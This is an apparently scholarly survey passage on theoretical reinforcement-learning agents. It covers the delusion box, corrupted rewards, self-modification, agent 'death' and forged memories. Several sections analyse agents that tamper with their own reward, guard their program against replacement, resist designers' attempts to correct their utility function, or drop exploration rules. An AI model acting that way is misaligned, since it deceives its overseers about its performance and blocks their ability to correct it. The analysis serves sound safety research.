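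*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) uses the same inversion in a proof. In its model, each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. The proof shows that for every combination of true rewards and corruption function, there is another with the true rewards inverted that gives exactly the same observations. An agent that collects 7 units of true reward over ten steps in one case collects 3 in the other, and it cannot tell which case it is in.

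"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The paper's example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could just as well be the corrupt one. One remedy the paper considers is to tell the agent that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where its designers have checked the sensors, but the designers have to supply that information.

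The agent in this problem is supposed to maximise true reward, so the ambiguity can make it fail at its task. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent maximises only the reward it observes, so it does no worse if the two descriptions are indistinguishable. Only its designers have reason to care which one is correct.

### Other ways of drawing the boundary

A person with access to the machinery may be able to tell the two levers apart. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments that use such access to find out which systems are agents and what they want. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on an icy strip of three squares can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to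 learn this, the mouse changes direction. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means.

An experimenter could investigate the lever in a similar way by setting the incoming reward to 0 on the wire that leads to the box. If the reward the agent receives drops to 0 when it pulls the lever, the box was passing on the incoming reward. If it stays at 1, the box was producing it. The agent cannot run this test because neither of its outputs controls the wire separately. The argument about the lever therefore limits what the agent can find out. The designers of a physical robot may well be able to settle the matter by testing such a wire, but the abstract model does not mention one. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers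 to include only variables that they know how to measure and change, and the incoming reward meets that condition only once somebody has specified where to measure it.

Even with such experiments, the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show that if a model omits the variable an agent values, their method labels that variable's causes as the agent's utility instead. If the delusion box was running the identity function, a modeller who recorded the reward entering the box but not the reward leaving it could conclude that the agent valued the reward the environment gave.

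What counts as an outcome also matters. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents each way of dividing the world into agent and environment as a matrix, with a row for each act, a column for each state of the environment and an outcome in each cell. It treats matrices that differ only by duplicate rows or columns as equivalent. If the outcomes are observed rewards, unaltered reward and overwritten reward give identical columns, with 1 for L and 0 for N, so the two merge. If the outcomes also include the reward before it reached the box, the columns differ and stay separate. An agent with a utility function over world states could care about that difference.

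The boundary around the agent is open to similar choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system has these properties depends on prior choices by the observer, which they call a reference frame. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also note that behaviour alone does not determine what a system's goal is, since one can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having that goal.

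Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They leave open how to choose a good frame. Their view supports the general idea that modellers draw the boundary between agent and environment, but the lever argument does not depend on their view, because it concerns one precisely defined kind of agent.

Jiang (2019) gives a mathematical example in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Programs that learn video games often shrink the screen image before processing it, and this step can count as part of the game or part of the player. Many algorithms behave identically either way, but the choice affects what theorists can prove about them. In Jiang's toy problem, two equally likely situations give rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner can only assign both a value of 0.5. If a theorist treats the situations as distinct,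 the standard analysis guarantees a reward of at least −0.5, which is meaningless when rewards cannot be negative. If the theorist treats them as one situation with a random reward, the analysis guarantees the same learner 0.5.

One can move the delusion box across the boundary in the same way. Ring and Orseau place it in the environment, so their agent tampers with its inputs. If the boundary instead encloses both the agent and the box, this larger agent receives accurate observations from the inner environment and scores them by rules it can rewrite. It behaves the same way towards the inner environment as before, but its self-delusion is now a change to its own scoring, so the utility calculation is no longer one of the protected parts.

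Memory can also lie outside the boundary. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. A reader who sees a folded page, for example, knows she has been there before. They prove that one can drop an observation from a history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation.

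They also trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, in some cases with the shortest path visible. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action that could not see it. The evidence that a visible path reduces the memory needed was weaker when the path was a fading trail left by the program itself. In that case, the reduction was statistically significant at only one program size.

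A universal agent would gain nothing from such a trail because it already remembers everything. But an agent with limited memory would have to read its trail through the delusion box, so a box program that replaced the whole observation would cut the agent off from part of its own memory.

### The case for the idealisation

Ring and Orseau open their paper by calling the agent's separation from its environment a "strong, unrealistic assumption". The assumption is useful because it isolates one kind of failure. If a real robot stopped cleaning and stared at a picture of a clean floor, the cause might be a corrupted memory, a bug in its scoring or too little computing power to work out what to do. The basic model rules out all three, so if its agent still abandons its task, the cause must be a utility function that depends only on the history.

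This is a good defence of the model as an explanation of why agents delude themselves, but it is less persuasive as a prediction that they will. The thresholds at which the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents start to use the box are calculated as if using it took no resources and carried no risk. A robot that needed energy for its box, or that risked destruction while it ignored its surroundings, might not use the box at a probability where the model predicts it would.

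The idealisation is more favourable to the knowledge-seeking agent than reality would be. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent avoids the delusion box, but their argument does not cover an agent that could also alter its own prior, memory or score. A program on a real computer may be able to alter all three.

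## When the agent's program is part of the world

A robot's program is stored on a physical device, and anyone who can reach the device can copy, edit or erase the program. Orseau and Ring's 2011 models let the world first read and then rewrite the agent's program, but an infinitely fast oracle outside the world still runs it.

### The simpleton gambit

In Orseau and Ring's first model, the world can read the agent's code but not change it, and it can make rewards depend on that code. In the simpleton gambit, the agent can get its highest possible reward only by turning itself into a program that always takes the same default action. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, a utility-maximising agent would accept. The entry adds that if the gambit isn't real, an agent that accepts it would do very badly, because it could no longer act to correct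 its mistake.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step over ten steps, or 6 in total. If the gambit is real, the simpleton will receive 1 per step, or 10 in total; otherwise it will receive nothing. The agent should accept if it thinks the gambit is more than 60% likely to be real. By its own standard, it loses nothing by giving up its intelligence for more reward, although its designers may have wanted an intelligent machine.

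The gambit led to a definition of mortality in which an agent is mortal if its code can change so that it no longer optimises its utility function. An agent that is dead in this sense may still have a working body that sends actions to the world.

### Code that the world can rewrite

The second half of the delusion-box paper adds write access. Ring and Orseau give each action three parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$$

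As before, $d_t$ is the box program and $a^e_t$ the ordinary action. The inner environment also receives $c'_t$, the program that the agent proposes to run next. The agent then receives

$$o_t = \langle o''_t, c_t \rangle$$

where $o''_t$ is the output of the box and $c_t$ is the program that the oracle will actually run at the next step. The world may return the proposed program, the old one or something else entirely.

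The returned program does not pass through the delusion box. If it did, the agent could set the box to replace every returned program with the agent's original program, and no world could kill the agent.

The agent's initial program, $c_0$, is the text of the following rule:

$$c_0(h) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} v_{t_h}(h,a)$$

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t\big(h', c(h')\big) \Big], \qquad h' = hao \qquad (4)$$

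In the basic model, the agent assumes that it will always choose its own next action, so line (3) takes a maximum over future actions. Equation (4) replaces that maximum with $c(h')$, the action chosen by whatever program the world returns. The agent predicts its own later choice if that program is $c_0$, and the default action from then on if it is a simpleton. The utility function $u$ is still the one in $c_0$, so the agent uses its present standards to judge what its successor achieves.

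Suppose a robot can work for a reward of 0.8 per step or cheat for a reward of 1. If it cheats, its owners will replace its program with one that earns nothing. Working for three steps earns 2.4. An agent using the basic model's equations values cheating at 3, because it assumes it will still be there to cheat again. Under equation (4), cheating is worth only 1, so the robot works.

The assumption that the inner environment cannot read the box program is harder to defend if the world can read the agent's code, because the code and history together determine which program the agent sends to the box. A computable world could not compute that program exactly for an uncomputable agent, but it could recognise the text of an agent known to use the box and respond to that.

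### The survival agent

The paper introduces a survival agent to study mortality separately from other goals. Its utility is 1 at each step when $c_t = c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and the agent counts utility over a fixed number of steps ahead. Learning about the world benefits the agent by helping it avoid danger, but only if it can learn safely.

According to Statement 5, the learning survival agent will stop exploring in some worlds. The argument uses a world, $q_A$, with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's program intact, while action 0 deletes it for one step, after which the world restores it. The deletion works as a negative reward, and once the agent is sufficiently confident that it is in $q_A$, losing one step is enough to deter it permanently from taking action 0.

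Ring and Orseau refer to an earlier proof about AIXI for the details, but a short calculation gives a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to $q_A$, and let $N$ be the number of steps it counts. If it plans to take action 1 throughout, it expects at least $pN$. A plan that begins with action 0 gives at most $N-1$ in $q_A$ and $N$ in any other world. The cautious plan is therefore certainly better when

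$$pN > p(N-1) + (1-p)N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The threshold is about 0.91 for an agent that counts ten steps and about 0.99 for one that counts a hundred. In a deterministic world, $p$ cannot fall as long as every observation matches $q_A$, so an agent that has passed the threshold has no reason to try action 0 again. It will therefore never find out whether the real world became harmless after the last deletion, or whether action 0 now leads to a shelter that it will later need.

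The survival agent generally has no reason to use the delusion box, because the box cannot protect the agent's code and may hide warnings of danger. However, if the world modifies agents for not using the box, the optimal survival agent uses it.

### When a reward-seeking agent becomes a survival agent

A mortal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can still lose reward only if it loses the program that operates the box. According to Statement 6, the optimal (informed) reward-seeking agent is, in a special case, equivalent to the optimal survival agent.

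The special case allows only two programs: the original agent and a simpleton that always takes action 0, proposes itself as the next program and sets the box to output 0. It also assumes that everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, fits into the part of the observation that the agent leaves unchanged, so the agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else.

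The argument has to show that the agent's reward is 1 exactly when its original program was in charge:

$$r_t = 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_{t-1} = c_0$$

If the original program chose the action at step $t$, it set the box to output a reward of 1, since a lower reward would not have been optimal. Otherwise, the simpleton chose the action and the reward was 0. The total reward therefore equals the number of steps at which the original program chose the action, so the agent maximises its reward by keeping that program running.

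The argument's indices are slightly off. The survival agent's utility depends on $c_t$, the program returned at the end of the step, but the argument uses $c_{t-1}$, the program that acted during the step. Over $N$ steps, the reward-seeking agent is certain to get the first reward and needs its program to survive only $N-1$ returns, while the survival agent's utility counts all $N$. The two agents could choose differently if a danger arose exactly at the last step. Giving the reward-seeking agent one more step would remove the difference.

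The limit to two programs matters much more. Suppose the world could also install a third program, a caretaker that only sets the box to 1. A reward-seeking agent would value the caretaker's rewards as much as its own, but a survival agent would count being replaced as death. If the original program had a 1% chance of being replaced by the simpleton at each step, while the world left caretakers alone, the reward-seeking agent could expect a total reward of about 63 over a hundred steps by staying as it was and 100 by becoming a caretaker, so it would choose to be replaced. This is the simpleton gambit with the delusion box supplying the reward.

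If the box is available, a reward-seeking agent protects whatever keeps its reward at the maximum. It protects its own program only if no other program would keep the reward there equally well. Ring and Orseau think their special case has a more general meaning, and that real reward-seeking agents can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This is plausible for a robot whose owners would switch off the box if they took control, but less plausible for a robot that could leave a simple script in charge.

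### Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally blind themselves when they use the box, so they miss any warnings. They still receive the returned program, but it reveals an attack only after the attack has succeeded.

Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeking agent either to find a safe state before using the box or to pursue its goal in the inner environment, unless that is too dangerous. It could find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

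The agent's impatience limits how much safety it will seek. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so a step spent on safety is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the agent's chance of success. For example, suppose the agent wants to see three indicator lights, which it can do in three steps using the box or in ten steps by going through a locked door. If being blind carries a 5% risk of deletion per step, using the box is worth $0.95^3 \times 2^{-3}$, or about 0.107. The route through the door would be worth less than 0.001 even if it were completely safe. The agent therefore uses the box at once. Because it can reach its goal only once, it has no reason to survive afterward.

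A prediction-seeking agent can earn utility for as long as it survives, so it has more to lose. Ring and Orseau again allow only two programs, but this time the simpleton passes on the inner environment's observations unaltered. In a complex world, these observations would cause many prediction errors, so the informed agent behaves much like a survival agent.

The resemblance is looser than in Statement 6 because the predictor makes only a limited number of errors in a deterministic world. If that limit is 100, an agent that counts a thousand steps would lose at most about a tenth of its utility by being replaced, whereas the reward-seeking agent would lose nearly all of its own.

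The informed agent already knows what the world will do, so it can use the box without missing any warnings. A learning agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs observations to learn how to survive, but each one may cause a prediction error, and getting it may be dangerous. Both authors suspect the learning agent will find the box "quite appealing".

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

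The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its program, because a simpleton would not explore intelligently. According to Statement 7, however, it cannot be reduced to a survival agent.

The argument uses a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If a modified agent receives only a predictable string of zeros, then surprise requires survival. But survival does not guarantee surprise, since an intact agent can sit in a quiet room and predict everything correctly. One direction of the equivalence therefore fails. (The paper's arrows are the wrong way round for the reasons it gives, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

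Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous". Under their definition, the agent also has a reason to accept death in exchange for enough information. It values only what its history will contain at one future moment, and the history remains intact after the program is gone. Suppose that moment is four steps away and safe exploration would halve $\rho(h)$ at each step, from 1 to 0.0625. A dangerous experiment would lower it to 0.01 at once and destroy the program. The agent prefers a utility of −0.01 to −0.0625, so it runs the experiment. A world could therefore offer it a version of the simpleton gambit in which it gains knowledge by giving up its program.

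### The score for being dead

The simpleton in Statement 6 receives a reward of 0 because it sets the box that way. The exact number is less important than it looks. If every step after replacement brought a constant reward $r_0$, and the original program were in charge for $S$ of the $N$ steps, the total would be

$$S + (N-S)\,r_0 = N r_0 + (1-r_0)\,S$$

For any $r_0$ below 1, the agent still does best by making $S$ as large as possible, because the box gives more reward than death does.

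Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine agents for which this can fail. They define death without mentioning code, through the hypotheses in AIXI's prior that stop producing output. The probability missing from the next observation after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where $\nu(e \mid ha)$ is the probability of observation $e$ in environment $\nu$. Martin and colleagues interpret $L$ as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no observation arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy needs a complete history as input.

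They prove that this kind of death has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. No designer has to choose the zero, because a future with no observations adds nothing to the expected reward. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't affect a reward-seeking agent's choices, but here it can, because it changes the value of living while the value of death stays at zero.

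If rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The agent's tendency to preserve itself therefore depends on the reward scale.

The change begins before rewards become negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a world in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The second row of the table gives the values for this world, and each of the other rows gives the values after adding a constant to both rewards.

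| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

In the third row, both rewards are positive, but the deadly action is already the better choice because a safe life is worth so little.

An agent with a delusion box can always give itself the highest reward on the scale, so its attitude to death depends only on how that reward compares with 0, the value of death. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent protects its program. Martin and colleagues say that an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 will seek death, but one with a delusion box would be indifferent, because it can give itself 0 at every step. On a scale from −2 to −1, even the best delusion is worse than death, so the agent looks for a way to die. Statement 6 therefore holds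 only if the highest reward is above the value of death.

This affects a safety mechanism that Martin and colleagues tentatively propose. A designer could give an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is able to, before it can make itself dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk and that a safe means of self-destruction is hard to design. If the reward scale included 0, the agent could also find a delusion box first and then have no reason to destroy itself.

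*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether the missing probability represents death. Its authors know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

One way to handle that ignorance is to assume the worst possible continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the results are the same as before. But in the world with the deadly action, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent values silence as if it would receive 1 at every remaining step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1.33, which is more than the safe action's value of 1. Adding a constant to every reward now changes both values equally, because the worst-case reward shifts by the same constant, so the agent no longer becomes suicidal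 when its rewards turn negative. The paper offers this pessimism as an alternative to treating silence as death, without claiming that it is justified.

Ring and Orseau's version of death does not depend on this dispute, because the world visibly returns a different program.

### Learning about danger

Statement 6 is about an agent that already knows its world, and Ring and Orseau again expect the learning agent to converge to the same behavior. Statement 5 gives one reason to doubt this, since a learning agent may avoid a safe action and so never discover that it is safe. Martin and colleagues show that a learning agent can also wrongly conclude that a dangerous action is safe.

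The true, dangerous environment has a safe twin that gives the same observations in the same relative proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe twin gains weight relative to the true environment. Only death could be evidence for the true environment over the twin, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

Suppose an agent considers two such worlds equally likely, and the dangerous one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving ten steps, it assigns the dangerous world a probability of about 26%, and after fifty, about 0.5%. But if it is in the dangerous world, the risk at the next step is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death goes to zero along the course of action it actually takes.

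According to the paper, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal in the sense that it would survive anything. An agent that always chooses a safe action over jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about the fall, so it may remain convinced that jumping would kill it.

An agent gets better evidence in a world like $q_A$, which restores its program, because it can see from its history that the program was gone. An agent whose program is permanently replaced cannot learn this way. A learning reward-seeking agent might therefore guard its program less carefully than the informed agent of Statement 6, because nothing has yet destroyed that program.

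### Three ways to value a modified self

Under equation (4), the agent uses its present utility function to judge futures in which another program controls it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares this with two alternatives. In the paper's models, each action combines an ordinary action with a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. The agent can make any such change at any time. This overstates what a real agent could do, but an agent that declines every harmful change under these conditions would also decline harmful changes if it had fewer options.

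A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that it will follow the modified policy after the change.

Their example is a chess program that receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns 0.3 per step by playing properly and would earn 0.05 per step by playing carelessly after the change. Suppose also that each step is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before.

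| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.75 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, because the new one will give every future the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses the change because it predicts that it would play badly afterwards.

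Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent adopts will choose actions as good as those of its original policy, measured by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that modify themselves when doing so is equally good. It applies only to histories that actually arise, so a new policy may contain bad instructions for situations the agent will never reach.

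A realistic knowledge-seeking agent would also have no reason to halve the numbers in its prior. It would evaluate the result with its present utility function, which uses the original prior, and by that measure it would have learned nothing. A hedonistic version would make the change, because it would score the future with the altered numbers.

The theorem does not rule out an agent deluding itself through its observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it send high rewards. A realistic reward-seeking agent keeps its original goal, and that goal makes the delusion box attractive.

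The theorem does not cover the simpleton gambit either, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on how it has modified itself. In the gambit, the world reads the agent's code and rewards the agent for having become a simpleton. A realistic agent would predict the reward and, if it was high enough, turn itself into a simpleton. The theorem also leaves out changes that somebody else makes to the agent, which equation (4) allows.

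Even where the theorem applies, its result may be unwelcome. If the designers get the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

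### What the oracle still protects

In Ring and Orseau's model of mortal agents, the environment can replace the agent's program but cannot interfere while it runs, because an oracle executes any code instantly and without error, however long the calculation. A real computer could overheat, run out of memory or lose power halfway through a decision.

Evaluation is protected in the same way, because as long as $c_0$ is running, it scores every possible future exactly as its code specifies. The world can still remove the utility function and the prior, which are part of that code, by returning a different program.

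The world cannot alter or erase the history either, though it can destroy the agent's program. In $q_A$, the program disappears for a step and then returns, and the oracle gives it the complete history, including the step it missed.

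## When the agent's memory is part of the world

An agent learns from its past only through the record it keeps, and on a real machine that record is a file that people or other programs can edit. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the record, while the agent's program stays fixed and its computing power is unlimited. The change may be accidental, such as amnesia after a collision, or made deliberately by someone who wants the agent to behave differently.

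### Histories that may be forged

In the basic model, the environment returns one observation at each step and the agent adds it to its history. Here the environment returns the whole history:

$$m_{t+1} := o_t, \qquad m_1 = \lambda$$

The agent's memory at step $t$ is $m_t$, and $\lambda$ is an empty memory. The output $o_t$ is now a complete list of past actions and observations, which may have the wrong length or false contents. The agent plans with its usual equations, using $m_t$ in place of the history $h$. At first, Orseau and Ring assume that the agent does not suspect that its memory has been altered, just as people generally do not suspect this of their own.

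| Kind of history | Definition | Can the agent check? |
|---|---|---|
| True | At every step, memory has one entry per past step, and no later memory changes an earlier entry | No |
| Counterfeit | Any history that is not true | Sometimes |
| Policy-consistent | Each recorded action is the one the agent's policy would choose after the observations recorded before it | Yes, by recomputing its choices |
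| Watch-consistent | The number of entries matches the number of steps that have really passed | Only with a reliable clock |

The agent cannot check whether its history is true because that depends on the whole series of memories, and the agent has only the latest one. The definition also has a small gap, since it does not require the recorded actions to be the ones the agent took. If the environment wrote "left" whenever a robot turned right and never changed the entry, the history would count as true. Orseau and Ring evidently mean to exclude this case, and their first theorem depends on excluding it.

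By Theorem 1, an agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit. Suppose a robot's policy is to sweep whenever it sees dirt, and its memory contains an entry in which it saw dirt and stood still. The robot can recompute what it would have done and conclude that the entry is false. A forged observation is harder to detect, because the robot can catch it only if it would have changed a later action. A robot that sweeps regardless of what it sees could never detect one this way. The check also assumes that the robot's program has never changed, because under an earlier program the robot might really have stood still.

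Theorem 2 shows how an environment can pass this check while repeatedly shortening the agent's memory. Suppose the history grows normally for ten steps, then the environment deletes the last five entries and changes the observation in the fifth entry. After ten more steps, the history has 15 entries, and the environment cuts it back to ten and changes the tenth observation. If this pattern continues, after 100 steps the agent has 50 entries and the environment has altered its memory ten times.

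The agent notices nothing because it chose its fifth action before it received the fifth observation. Every action that could have depended on that observation has been erased, so the remaining actions are all ones the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment can get more information out of the agent this way than the agent can detect. An interrogator with this power could ask a question, note the reply, erase the exchange and try a different wording. The agent would remember only the last attempt.

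### Which agents can detect the forgery

An agent with a reliable clock would notice that its memory held only 50 entries after 100 steps. To deceive it, the environment has to invent the missing entries, including the actions the agent would have taken. The environment cannot in general compute those actions, because it is a computable program and the agents in these models are uncomputable.

According to Statement 1, an environment can nevertheless alter a prediction-seeking agent's history infinitely often while keeping it both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. Orseau and Ring start with two worlds that record the agent's history accurately. One shows the agent a 0 at every step and the other a 1. In either world, the agent soon predicts perfectly, and they argue that its behaviour is computable from some step $T$ onwards. A third world behaves like the world of 0s until step $T$.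 It then replaces the agent's entire history at every step, alternating between one in which the agent has seen only 1s and one in which it has seen only 0s. Both histories are policy-consistent and watch-consistent.

The third world's program needs only a finite list of the agent's actions up to $T$ and a computable rule for the rest. Such a program exists even if nobody could find it. The argument shows that the agent's predictions settle down but largely assumes that its actions do too, so it is not a full proof.

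Statement 2 extends the result to the reward-seeking agent, which in some environments stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Citing *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring accept that a suitable exploration strategy would let the agent eventually learn every environment. But the agent must still spend a growing share of its time collecting reward, and in some environments it does so by a computable strategy. If the environment can predict when the agent will be collecting reward, it can forge the record during those periods.

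The knowledge-seeking agent does better. According to Statement 3, an environment can alter the agent's history only finitely many times if the history is to remain policy-consistent and watch-consistent. To forge the agent's actions reliably, an environment would have to predict them. If it could always do so, some other world would respond identically to every action the agent takes but differently to an action it never takes. The agent would never find out which world it was in, which contradicts Orseau's proof that it explores its world optimally in the long run.

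Orseau and Ring caution that an environment might build a false history without predicting anything, by applying a mechanical transformation to the real one. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same and the swap would change it. To complete the argument, one would have to show that every other such transformation also fails.

The proof that the agent explores optimally assumes a reliable memory, so it does not directly cover an agent whose memory the environment has already altered. "Finitely often" also sets no limit, so even a million forgeries would be compatible with the statement, and detecting a forgery does not restore the lost entries. Most importantly for anyone building a robot, the argument depends on the agent being uncomputable. If a knowledge-seeking robot ran a deterministic program on an ordinary computer, a world with a copy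 of the program and enough computing power could predict everything the robot did.

### Protecting part of the memory

Orseau and Ring say that encryption could protect an agent's history only in worlds that let the agent change its own memory, which the two worlds in Statement 1 do not. Orseau told Muehlhauser that obfuscation can only delay people who tamper with memories, even in a natural brain.

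*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests giving the agent a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent would store secret keys there and use them to compute authentication codes for the rest of its memory. If someone altered an entry without the key, the entry would no longer match its code. The agent would then have a reason to protect its secure memory, whatever its goal.

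This restores the Cartesian boundary around a few bytes. It would stop the forgeries in Theorem 2, because each one changes an observation. But someone could still restore an old copy of the memory along with its old, valid code. To detect that, the agent would also need something like a counter in its secure memory.

An agent might also leave marks in its surroundings as a second record. Martin and colleagues trained programs that left useful trails, but only unintentionally, and it remains open whether an agent could learn to make such marks on purpose. In Orseau and Ring's model the marks would help little, because the agent would see them only through the memory that the environment writes.

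### Why a forgetful agent may need to act at random

AIXI always has a deterministic optimal policy. Orseau and Ring's Theorem 3 shows that a reward-seeking agent may not have one if the environment can alter the agent's memory. They construct an environment that leaves only the latest output there. The output is either $o_0$, with a reward of 0, or $o_1$, with a reward of 1. The environment returns $o_0$ at the first two steps and records the agent's second action, $a_2$. From the third step on, it returns $o_0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$ and $o_1$ if the agent does anything else.

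Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, and its deterministic policy chooses L at the second step, when its memory is $o_0$. At the third step its memory is $o_0$ again, so it chooses L again, earns 0 and returns to the same memory. This repeats at every later step. A policy that chose R would fail in the same way, so every deterministic policy averages 0.

An agent that tosses a coin at each step will differ from its second action half the time, for an average reward of ½. With more actions, the chance of repeating $a_2$ is $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so the average reward is

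$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Orseau and Ring's proof gives the average as $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ instead, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats this expression. The two expressions are equal only when there are two actions.

| Number of actions | Average reward from the construction | Average reward as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

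The first row confirms the error, since an agent with only one action must always repeat it and can never earn anything. The theorem still holds after the correction, which strengthens it. Orseau and Ring describe the deterministic agent as "arbitrarily worse", and the corrected gap approaches 1, the largest possible, as the number of actions grows.

Tossing a coin is not the best policy either. Suppose the agent chooses L with probability 0.9 when its memory is $o_0$, and always chooses R when its memory is $o_1$. If its second action was L, it will eventually choose R, earn 1 and go on choosing R forever. If its second action was R, which happens a tenth of the time, it averages about 0.47. Its overall average is about 0.95. Raising the probability of L brings the average closer to 1, but if that probability is exactly 1, the agent never leaves $o_0$ and earns nothing.

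Game theorists call this problem imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single agent with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomise, but a forgetful one may. They call an agent absentminded if it can pass through the same situation twice without telling the two visits apart, as happens in Theorem 3. In their running example, the player gets the largest payoff, 5, only by taking two different actions in what looks to it like the same situation. The best deterministic strategy gets a payoff of 1, while choosing between the two actions with equal probability gets an expected payoff of 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25.

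The expected payoff in such games is a polynomial in the probabilities of the player's actions. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), the converse also holds, so maximising a polynomial over such probabilities can be written as a decision problem with imperfect recall. Imperfect recall makes planning harder. Tewolde and colleagues note that the best strategy can be found in polynomial time if the player has perfect recall, but that the problem is NP-hard without it, even in very shallow games.

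Randomness also protects an agent from opponents that can predict it. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* compares Theorem 3 to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. A player who can predict the other always wins, but no player can expect to win more than half the time against a fair coin. Hibbard also ran software experiments in which two players learned each other's habits with lookup tables. A player's table grew when that player won and shrank when that player lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources. More frequent random choices made the contest stable.

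However, if an agent's random policy could have chosen any action, no single entry in its memory can prove that the memory was forged. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its history.

### An agent that knows its memory may be false

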